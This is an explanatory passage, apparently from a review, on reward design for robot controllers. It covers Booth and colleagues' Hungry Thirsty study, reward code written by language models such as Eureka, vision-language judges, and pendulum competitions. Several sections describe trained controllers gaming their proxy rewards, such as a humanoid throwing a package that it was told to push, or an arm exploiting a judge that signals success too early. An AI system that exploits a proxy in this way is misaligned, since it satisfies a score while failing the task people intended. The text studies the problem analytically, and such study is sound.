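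*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes another, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference controller. Hacking occurs when the best controller for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that its method of correcting rewards prevents hacking. For a robot, the reference could be the controller already in service. The robot's owner would usually be content with a new controller that is reliably better, even if the proxy ranks some bad controllers in the wrong order.

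### Four numbers for a hungry, thirsty agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people write rewards in practice, using a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

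The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In this order, they apply when the agent is:

- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- thirsty but not hungry
- neither

The metric corresponds to (0, 0, 1, 1). The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously favour drinking forever, which left 5,196 candidate rewards.

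They first used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. In each setting, they trained ten agents per reward for 2,000 episodes and summed the task metric over all of training.

The reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 agents per setting, the agents averaged about 6 hunger-free steps per episode at 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. The reward (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5) gave about 50 such steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and only 5 with 0.5. A likely reason is that at 0.5, food five steps away counts for only 3% of its value. This reward also penalizes hunger alone slightly more than hunger and thirst together, so drinking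 while hungry immediately lowers the reward, and its later benefit is almost entirely discounted.

To see how common such changes were, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by task metric in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for unrelated ones. They then compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN), using 107 expert-written rewards and 5,000 training episodes.

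| Comparison | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
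| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another with a discount factor of 0.99, it has about a 54% chance of beating it with 0.8, barely better than a coin toss. Even PPO and A2C, the two most similar algorithms, agree on which reward is better for only about five in eight pairs of rewards.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting a reward to an algorithm. A reward is overfitted if it performs better than an alternative in the settings used to choose it but worse over a wider range of settings.

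Some of the disagreement is probably noise, which pulls τ towards zero, because an average over ten agents is rough. Agents trained with the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) first averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps over training with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In a repeat with 30 agents per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a much smaller but still large gap. The score also mixes the speed of learning with the final result, because the researchers measured it throughout training, so a reward that slowly produced an excellent controller would rank low.

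The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99, (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), transferred to other settings better than the τ values might suggest. It depends only on hunger and equals the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 on every step, so in runs of fixed length it ranks controllers exactly as the metric does. In the 1,000-agent repeats, it did at least as well at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had been best there. It clearly underperformed only when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The unmodified metric was also the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

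### What the experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Most were graduate students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and one was a postdoctoral researcher. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could see an agent's task metric and return while it trained. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

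All but one expert shaped the reward, though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. The researchers calculated the best controller for each submitted reward without trial and error, then scored it on the task metric in 100 test episodes, so a poor score could not be due to incomplete training. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but with them in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, which was meant to cover any placement.

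One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and submitted a reward of 1 per step for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. The best controller for this reward stays at the water and drinks forever. On the 4 × 4 grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps until it is thirsty, and walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way out, about 10 at the food and −9 on the way back, an average of roughly 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on every step that it isn't thirsty.

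This is the same mistake as in the soccer robot example. The numbers rank the four situations sensibly, but the algorithm adds them up over time, so a small reward that is easy to repeat can outweigh a large one that is hard to reach. The researchers recorded what participants said as they worked. In 83% of sessions, the participant judged how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

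Overfitting was also common. The study reports a rate of 68%, but this covers only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. The researchers retrained agents on each person's rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. For 15 of the 22, a reward that the person had tried and rejected beat the final choice by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps (four per episode) with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward scored 138,092 with DDQN and the submitted one scored 1,031.

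This is a harsh test, because nobody asked the participants for a reward that would work with other algorithms. The researchers also set aside each person's own algorithm and settings, and the reward each person finally chose may well have been the best one for that setup. The result matters more to someone who copies a published reward into a different training setup, or who uses one reward to compare two algorithms. If the reward was tuned on one of the two, that algorithm may win only because of the tuning.

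### Does a gridworld tell us anything about robots?

The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a robotics company. Hungry Thirsty has no motors, sensor noise or falls, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain. An engineering team would also spend much more than an hour on a reward, and could watch the robot misbehave and correct the formula.

But writing a reward for the gridworld was easier than writing one for a robot. The participants had to choose only four numbers, and they had an exact definition of success that would itself have worked as the reward. A walking robot's reward must balance several competing aims, and its designer may have no single agreed metric to check it against. There is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in robot rewards, though more time and testing should catch some of them.

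Designing rewards by trial and error is also common outside gridworlds. In a separate survey by the same team, 22 of 24 practitioners (92%) had used it on their most recent reward, and 12 had been working on a robotics task. Knox and colleagues found the same habit throughout the driving research they surveyed. Many practitioners look beyond the reward. Eighteen had watched the trained agent's behaviour and 15 had plotted a performance metric, while only six had plotted return. Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

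Training without shaping is often impractical. An untrained controller will fall off its bicycle long before it rides 1,000 m, so it would learn nothing from a reward given only at the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm used separate networks for balancing and steering. About twenty years later, other researchers with better algorithms trained a single controller to do both without shaping, so how much help a controller needs depends partly on the algorithm. Researchers are still looking for ways to get denser feedback from success alone. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) presents one such method and describes earlier ones that shape the reward with an estimate of the probability of future success.

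Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the problem and one to train the controller. The training reward is treated as a setting, like the learning rate. An engineer can retune it whenever the algorithm or discount factor changes and still compare the resulting controllers using the first reward.

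## Rewards written by language models: success scores that miss the instruction

A language model can write reward code and revise it based on training results, which automates the trial and error that people do by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop of this kind that several later systems copied.

### Eureka's loop and its separate task score

Eureka gives GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a controller on each one and measures how well the controller does the task. GPT-4 then receives the code of the best candidate, its task score and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. One search lasts five rounds.

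The loop needs a task score because the candidates' returns aren't comparable. Doubling every number in a reward doubles the return without changing which controller is best, so a loop that selected by return would favour code with large numbers in it. Ma and colleagues therefore define the problem as finding the reward $R$ that maximises

$$F(\mathcal{A}(R)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the controller that training produces from $R$, and $F$ is the task score, which they call the fitness function. For a cart balancing a pole, $F$ is how long the pole stays up.

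Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Both figures are calculated from $F$, which also guided the search, so they don't measure anything that $F$ leaves out. In one task, two robot hands are meant to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but $F$ only measures whether the spout is close to the bucket. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want. When they replaced the automatic feedback with written comments from a person, a simulated humanoid ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its steadier gait.

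A stricter task score can include some of these requirements, but someone still has to think of each condition in advance. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, used a similar loop and required a four-legged robot to reach 2 m/s within 0.8 seconds and hold that speed to the end of a five-second run, without falling or drifting more than 2 m sideways.

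### A package thrown to its goal

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for controllers that pass the task score but don't follow the instruction. They ran Eureka's loop with GPT-5 on 16 simulated tasks, 12 for a robot arm at a table and four for a humanoid. One instruction told the humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while staying in contact with it. Eureka's controllers got the package to the goal in 95% of runs, but they did so by throwing it instead of pushing it.

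To measure such departures, the researchers sent videos of the trained controllers to GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It rated how well each video followed the instruction, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). Each task had three training runs, with five videos per run and four ratings per video. The "alignment rate" is the average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues say they divided by 5, but that can't produce a value below 0.2, and some of their results are 0. If they instead converted a rating of 1 to 0 and a rating of 5 to 1, Eureka's 0.29 on the package task corresponds to an average rating of about 2.2, close to "mostly incorrect".

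Tasks with high success rates usually had high alignment rates too. Eureka succeeded in at least 95% of runs on ten of the 16 tasks, and its alignment rate was 0.88 or higher on eight of those. The exceptions were the package task and a task in which the arm stands a peg upright.

The Reward Design Agent adds video to the feedback used to revise rewards. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, it examines images from three runs of each controller and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1. The candidate with the highest average goes into the next round, together with a description of what went wrong. GPT-5 still receives the success rate when it revises the code, but the visual scores determine which candidate is kept.

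In one round of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the rear face at 0.5 and rewrote it to require continuous contact with both palms. It also multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of that reward, whereas multiplying by the average would have given it half. Success reached 100% within the first two rounds, while alignment rose from 0.30 to about two thirds over all five rounds.

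| Task | Eureka: success | Eureka: alignment | Agent: success | Agent: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a peg upright | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stack cubes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Plug in a charger | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Push a package | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Basketball layup | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of 12 tabletop tasks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
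| Mean of 4 humanoid tasks | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka scores higher on success, but the agent does on alignment. With three training runs per task, one failed run can change a success rate by a third, so the difference in success is weak evidence.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the video analysis. In a test on the package and charger tasks, adding video analysis without subtasks raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Adding subtasks as well raised them to 0.84 and 1.00. But in the table, the full agent's success rates on these two tasks average only 0.84, so the subtasks may have added almost nothing.

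GPT-4.1 probably misjudged the basketball task. It gave the agent's controllers a perfect score, although their success rate was zero and Lee and colleagues observed that the rewards for catching the ball kept the controllers from learning to throw it at the basket. Without basketball, the agent's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings because GPT-5 had chosen the rewards, but the two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. The researchers describe no comparison with human ratings.

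### When the language model also writes the metric

Eureka can't start without a task score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, which needs only a written description of the robot and its goal. A language model proposes a metric, then writes code that calculates it from recorded runs and ranks the candidate rewards. It does this three times, and the system picks the best reward by a vote among the three programs.

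LEARN-Opt and Eureka were each run ten times on five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. New controllers were then trained on the final rewards and scored with hand-written metrics, which only Eureka had used in its search. The results below come from four random seeds that were not used in the search.

| Metric | Original reward | Eureka, mean | LEARN-Opt, mean | Eureka, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 |
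|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole angle error, squared, × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter's distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Speed of four-legged "ant" | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Speed of humanoid | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

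On average, both systems did worse than the original reward on every task. Their best runs beat it on four out of five tasks, though often by less than the uncertainty. Eureka's results here are much weaker than the 83% in the original study, which used a larger model and twice as many candidates per round.

The best-of-ten columns also overstate how well both systems perform, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked each winner using the same test results they report. They needed the hand-written metrics to pick the winners, so a user without a metric couldn't have done the same. Giving LEARN-Opt the metrics during its search helped considerably on some tasks. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46.

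LEARN-Opt's rewards may also overfit the random seed used in the search. When the researchers trained with that seed again, the drawer stayed open for 36% of steps on average, compared with 15% for the four new seeds. The ant's speed was 6.27 with the old seed and 5.30 with the new ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because Eureka often showed the opposite pattern and results varied widely between runs. Such overfitting would matter mainly to someone who reuses the reward to train another controller, as with the rewards that Booth and colleagues' experts overfitted to an algorithm.

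### Comparing judges by the controllers they help to train

Some learned judges estimate progress at every frame of a video instead of rating the whole run. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares its Agentic Reward System with five others: LRM, R²VLM, SOLE-R1, Robometer and TOPReward. In this system, a vision-language model first lists the events in a video, such as a grasp or a drop. A second agent, which can use the same model, looks again at the frames around each event and corrects the list. It then draws a progress curve from 0 to 1 that can fall after a setback.

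All the systems scored the same 4,096 simulated runs of long tasks, of which 2,204 had succeeded. If $p_t$ is the estimated progress at frame $t$, training kept a block of ten actions only when

$$p_{t+10} - p_t > 0.$$

The same pretrained controller then learned to imitate the blocks that each system had kept. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it compares the judges on the same data, with the same learner, by the number of tasks completed.

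The researchers also tested the judges directly, on 500 videos of an arm moving one of two objects. They first gave the judges the correct instruction and measured the rank correlation between estimated progress and time, where 1 is perfect. They then gave an instruction that named the other object and measured the share of the video in which estimated progress did not rise.

| System | Correlation with time | No false progress | Action blocks kept | Success of trained controller |
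|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 100% | 44.2% |
| LRM | 0.828 | 89.3% | 13.7% | 38.6% |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 18.4% | 13.6% | 41.5% |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 36.1% | 52.6% | 44.8% |
| Robometer | 0.983 | 24.0% | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| TOPReward, larger version | 0.945 | 38.3% | 67.9% | 47.6% |
| Agentic Reward System | 0.995 | 91.8% | 66.9% | 57.9% |

Robometer's estimates followed time almost perfectly, but they also rose during 76% of the average wrong-object video. A program that ignored the images and counted frames would score 1 on the first test, but it would keep every action, so its controller would do no better than the one trained without selection. LRM rarely credited the wrong object but produced the worst controller, because its estimates moved in coarse steps and training discarded most of the useful actions. A judge that read progress from the simulator's internal state reached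 66.5%, higher than the best video judge.

Hu and colleagues also tested their system on a physical robot that fastens three screws on a washing machine. A controller trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 58.0% of 200 trials. Adding all the recorded robot runs lowered the success rate to 50.5%. Adding only the actions that the system selected raised it to 72.0%, and showing the judge three captioned example images brought it to 81.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

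### Agreement with people, and a judge that rewards failure

A learned judge is another proxy, and its mistakes can be obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot successfully opened a drawer.

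On average, vision-language models agree fairly well with people when judging robot videos. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a model fine-tuned to grade these videos gave the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, with a rank correlation of 0.76. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 240 clips that people had labelled as gaining or losing progress. The models matched 87% to 95% of the "gaining" labels and 78% to 89% of the "losing" ones.

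Those figures may overstate how well the models follow the motion, because most of the "gaining" clips came from the start of an episode and almost none of the "losing" clips did. Zhao and Yang therefore also played the clips backwards, which should reverse the correct answer. On the "losing" clips, the models were right in both directions only 62% to 79% of the time. Adding a false claim of progress as text beside the images also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

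Agreement on ordinary videos is weak evidence of how a judge will perform when a controller trains against it. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of videos as successes, and every one of these errors shows the gripper holding an object in front of the target. A controller that learns this pose can earn the reward in every run without finishing the task.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's output of success or failure as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often signaled success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object. In another task, placing a can, it classified as successful 26.1% of the clips in which the robot had not yet succeeded.

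The Reward Design Agent uses its judge's visual scores to choose among 20 or 40 candidate rewards per task, while the controllers train on rewards written as ordinary code. This gives the controllers less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, though the basketball result suggests that selection can still favour a reward because the judge is wrong.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the errors by rewriting the judge's instruction before training. A second vision-language model proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that worked better on a few demonstrations, according to

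$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

This weighting treats a false success as far worse than a missed one, because a missed success slows learning while a false one trains the controller to do something else. For the can, the new instruction cut false successes from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes detected fell from 100% to 68.8%. These rates come from the same demonstrations the software used to choose the wording, and a controller in training may reach situations that no demonstration contains. Even so, the change raised success rates in several simulated tasks. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, controllers trained with the revised judge did about as well as those trained with a hand-written success test.

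## Pendulum rigs: controllers ranked by a score they were not trained on

A sensor at the pivot measures a pendulum's angle, so judging the pendulum takes no vision-language model. Researchers can train a controller on one number and easily rank it by another. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) did this with a physical cart-pole, a cart on a rail that has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. They updated a learning algorithm from 2005 and trained it directly on a machine built from standard factory components. On this machine, a command takes about a tenth of a second to affect the measurements. The controller acts 20 times a second, so it also receives its recent states and actions as inputs to allow for the delay.

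### Lowest cost, but not the steadiest balance

Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. In *NFQ2.0*, hitting the end of the rail costs 1 and ends the run, getting close to the end costs 0.05 per step, and most other positions cost 0.01. Near the centre of the rail, the cost depends on the pole's angle from upright, $\alpha$:

$$c = 0.01 \times \frac{1 - \cos\alpha}{2}.$$

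This penalty falls from 0.01 when the pole hangs down to 0 when it is upright. With the discount factor of 0.98, a penalty of 0.01 at every step forever adds up to only 0.5, so the controller can never reduce its total penalty by crashing on purpose.

Lange and colleagues argue that such a cost is part of the learning set-up and may change from one experiment to the next, so it doesn't allow a meaningful comparison with other controllers. They measure the pole's behaviour instead:

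- $n$ is the number of steps until the pole first comes within 10° of upright.
- $N$ is the number of steps until it enters that range and stays there.
- $e_\infty$ is the average size of the angle error while balancing, normally measured from step 200.

They trained five times from scratch. After each training episode, they ran one test of up to 400 steps with exploration off. They picked the controller with the lowest average cost from each training run.

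| Training run | Average cost per step | $N$ (steps) | $e_\infty$ (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 69 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 70 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 61 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 72 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 59 | 1.60 |

Ranking the controllers by cost is useful for choosing one that swings the pole up fast, but misleading for choosing one that holds it steady. The controllers from runs 3 and 5 have the lowest cost because they swing the pole up fastest. The one from run 2 balances most steadily, but this has almost no effect on its cost. A constant error of 1.67° adds about 2.1 millionths to the cost per step, and one of 1.25° adds 1.2 millionths. Over the about 340 steps after the swing-up, the difference adds up to 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the cost of a single step with the pole hanging down.

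Lange and colleagues also tried a cost without shaping, which adds 0.01 per step until the pole is roughly upright and nothing after that. One of five training runs never found the target. The other four took 162 episodes on average to produce their best controller, compared with 93 for the shaped cost. Their swing-ups were no faster than those trained with the shaped cost, so shaping did no measurable harm.

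The separate metrics were most useful when the researchers changed the cost function partway through training. They continued training from one good controller and tested each stage in five longer runs.

| Stage | $N$ (steps) | $e_\infty$ (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller, with three speed commands | 71.4 | 1.24 |
| Same network, with 33 speed commands and no further training | 64.2 | 0.77 |
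| After two episodes with the unshaped cost | 54.4 | 0.85 |
| Shaping restored inside a much narrower target range | 50.4 | 0.60 |
| Small extra cost for every movement | 46.2 | 0.54 |

The unshaped cost was zero for any angle up to about 66°, so training did not reward the controller for holding the pole straighter than that, and its balance slowly got worse. The final target range was only about 2.6° on either side. The improvement in the table can't all be attributed to the cost, because the largest gain in steadiness came from finer speed commands and the researchers also raised the discount factor to 0.999.

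### Why stopping short can earn more reward

For small angles, the cost in *NFQ2.0* is nearly proportional to the square of the error. In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) had already found that squared penalties can leave a large error after the movement has finished, called a steady-state error. Their controller had to raise a weighted arm from hanging straight down to horizontal. The penalty at each step was 5 times the squared angle error plus 0.1 times the squared speed, in radians and radians per second. The arm moved quickly but stopped about 0.14 radians (8°) from the target on average. The reward didn't penalise motor effort, so saving effort could not explain this error.

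For a simplified calculation with their weights, suppose two controllers move the arm at a constant speed for ten steps of 0.02 seconds and then hold it still. The first moves at 7.85 radians per second and covers the whole 1.57 radians, while the second moves at 7.15 radians per second and stops 0.14 radians short.

| Penalty, without discounting | Exact | Lazier |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, first ten steps | 61.6 | 51.1 |
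| Angle error, first ten steps | 35.1 | 39.1 |
| Each later step | 0 | 0.098 |

The lazier controller is about 6.5 ahead when the arm stops. Without discounting, its remaining error would cancel that lead after another 66 steps. With a discount factor of 0.98, its later penalties total at most 0.098 × 50 = 4.9 when discounted to the moment the arm stops, so it has the higher return however long the run lasts.

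Squaring makes the penalty for speed much larger than the penalty for a small error. If the penalties used absolute values with the same weights, the exact controller would already have a total reward about 3 higher when the arm stopped, and the less accurate one would lose another 0.7 on every later step. Engel and Babuška tried absolute values, and the average error fell to 0.045 radians. They also tried square roots, which emphasise small errors even more, and the average error rose to 0.25 radians. Learning had become unstable, so some controllers ended up accurate while others kept oscillating or stopped in the wrong place. This looks like under-optimisation, since the reward did penalise the remaining errors.

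### A competition score that exists only after the run

The AI Olympics with RealAIGym is a series of contests in which every team's controller runs on the same kind of pendulum. The second contest took place at the IROS robotics conference in 2024, and Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, report the results. The pendulum has two links, 0.2 and 0.3 m long, and a motor at each joint. In the "pendubot" track the controller drives the shoulder, and in the "acrobot" track it drives the elbow. The other motor may only compensate for friction, with a small torque. The controller has ten seconds to swing the hanging pendulum up and balance it. A trial succeeds if the tip is above a set height at the end. (The report gives this height as 0.45 cm, evidently a misprint for 0.45 m.)

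The performance score for a trial is

$$S_p = c_{\text{succ}}\Big[1 - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\tanh(w_i c_i)\Big],$$

where $c_{\text{succ}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The five costs $c_i$ measure swing-up time, energy, torque, jerkiness of the torque and joint speed. The tanh function squeezes each weighted cost into the range from 0 to 1.

| Cost | Weight in simulation | Weight on hardware |
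|---|---|---|
| Swing-up time | π/20 | π/20 |
| Energy | π/60 | π/60 |
| Torque | π/20 | π/100 |
| Jerkiness | 10π | π/4 |
| Joint speed | π/400 | π/400 |

A one-second swing-up loses 0.03 points for time, and a five-second one loses 0.13. A failed attempt loses all its points, so a slow, reliable controller can easily beat a fast one that sometimes falls. Jerkiness counts forty times as much in simulation as on hardware. A jerkiness of 0.05 newton metres lowers the score by 0.18 points in simulation and by less than 0.01 on hardware. A controller's simulation and hardware scores are therefore on different scales, and only the rankings are comparable.

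Simulated controllers also receive a robustness score,

$$S_r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_j c_j,$$

where each $c_j$ is the share of swing-ups that fail under one kind of difficulty. The six difficulties are errors in the physical model, noisy speed measurements, noisy torque, slow motors, delayed measurements and random pushes. The organisers tried most of them at 21 levels of severity, and tested pushes with 50 random patterns. On the real rig, they gave the pendulum unannounced pushes during the scored trials instead.

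### What the four finalists trained on

All four finalists used reinforcement learning, and none used the score as its step-by-step reward. Calì, Sinigaglia and colleagues, who built the entry EvolSAC, explain in *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (2024) that the score can't be calculated at each step because it depends on the whole trajectory.

The entry MC-PILCO minimised a cost that increased with the pendulum's distance from upright and levelled off far from that position. The cost did not include energy or torque. MC-PILCO first learned a statistical model of the pendulum from recorded data, then improved the controller on simulated runs of that model, with random pushes added.

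AR-EAPO used a simple quadratic cost but maximised the average reward per step over an endless run. Without discounting, a lasting error keeps its full weight, which avoids one cause of the problem that Engel and Babuška found. The objective also included a bonus for random actions. The controller could act with little randomness while balancing, so in training it kept dropping the pendulum and swinging it up again. These drops gave it practice from many different positions, although a drop at the end of a competition trial would score zero.

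HistorySAC's reward resembled the score most closely. The reward subtracted penalties for angle error, speed, torque, changes in torque and mechanical power at each step. It had no term for success or swing-up time, although the angle penalty encouraged the controller to swing up successfully and quickly.

EvolSAC was the only finalist to optimise the score directly, which it did in a second stage of training. The first stage used a substitute reward that increased with height and included penalties for torque and jerkiness. Above a set height, it also included a bonus for keeping the links in line and a penalty for movement. This stage was necessary because the score gives no feedback until the pendulum balances. The result also depended on the maximum torque. With a limit of 1.5 newton metres, controllers tended to settle with the links folded together. With a limit of 5, they learned quickly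 at first but then used too much force to balance. Calì and colleagues chose a limit of 3.

In the second stage, an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the network's parameters, scored each version over a complete run and moved towards the better ones. This raised the acrobot's score from 0.504 to 0.524 and the pendubot's from 0.567 to 0.596. Calì and colleagues added noise to the actions during this stage because the algorithm might otherwise have found one excellent but fragile trajectory. Robustness hardly changed. The acrobot lost 0.008 points, ending at 0.692, and the pendubot lost 0.004, ending at 0.796. Training on the substitute reward had evidently not maximised the score, but this search found only small gains near its starting point.

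### The rankings change on the real pendulum

Each finalist had ten trials per track on the hardware.

| Track and entry | Simulation score | Robustness score | Hardware successes | Average hardware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Acrobot: AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.34 |
| Acrobot: EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 |
| Acrobot: MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.36 |
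| Pendubot: HistorySAC | 0.68 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
| Pendubot: AR-EAPO | 0.66 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Pendubot: EvolSAC | 0.60 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |
| Pendubot: MC-PILCO | 0.48 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 | 0.64 |

On the acrobot, MC-PILCO went from last to first and HistorySAC from first to third, and four of the six pairs of entries changed order. On the pendubot, three pairs changed order.

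MC-PILCO rose in the ranking because the team trained a new controller for the hardware. The simulated version had learned from one unaltered simulator, so it failed many of the tests that changed the physics. The hardware version learned from data recorded on the rig, which included effects that the simulator left out. A single rig also keeps roughly the same physics from trial to trial, so the sensitivity to changed physics that had greatly lowered MC-PILCO's robustness score hardly mattered.

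The other three controllers trained in simulation. The HistorySAC team adjusted its simulator to match recordings from the rig, but the controller still lost most of its reliability on the acrobot. EvolSAC's first controller was not robust enough on the hardware, so the team retrained it with random variations in the simulated physics. In the team's own pendubot tests, the new version succeeded 80% of the time without pushes and 30% to 80% of the time with them. The team couldn't attend the conference to tune it on site, which may partly explain why it succeeded only twice in the final. But AR-EAPO succeeded in 18 of 20 trials without a fitted simulator or randomised physics, which Wiebe and colleagues credit to the varied trajectories in its training.

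These reversals are weak evidence about which reward was best. HistorySAC did badly on the acrobot although its reward was close to the score, and MC-PILCO won with a much cruder cost function. The entries also differed in algorithm, training data and time spent on the rig, and those differences seem to have mattered more than the reward.

In the third contest, in 2025, the controller that scored highest in simulation again did not win. Controllers now had to recover from any starting position, according to *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025) from DFKI, the German research centre that organises the series. The winner of both tracks used model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions from a model and carries out only the beginning of the plan. In simulation, AR-EAPO had beaten this controller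 by 0.658 to 0.630 in DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* and by 0.759 to 0.726 in DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results*.

According to *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2026), teams in the fourth contest, in August 2026, developed their controllers directly on the hardware and did not receive the pendulum's physical parameters. That paper's model predictive controller won both tracks, according to LAR's *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026). All the controllers in the 2024 final were learned, but no learned controller has won a track since.

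### How much ten trials can show

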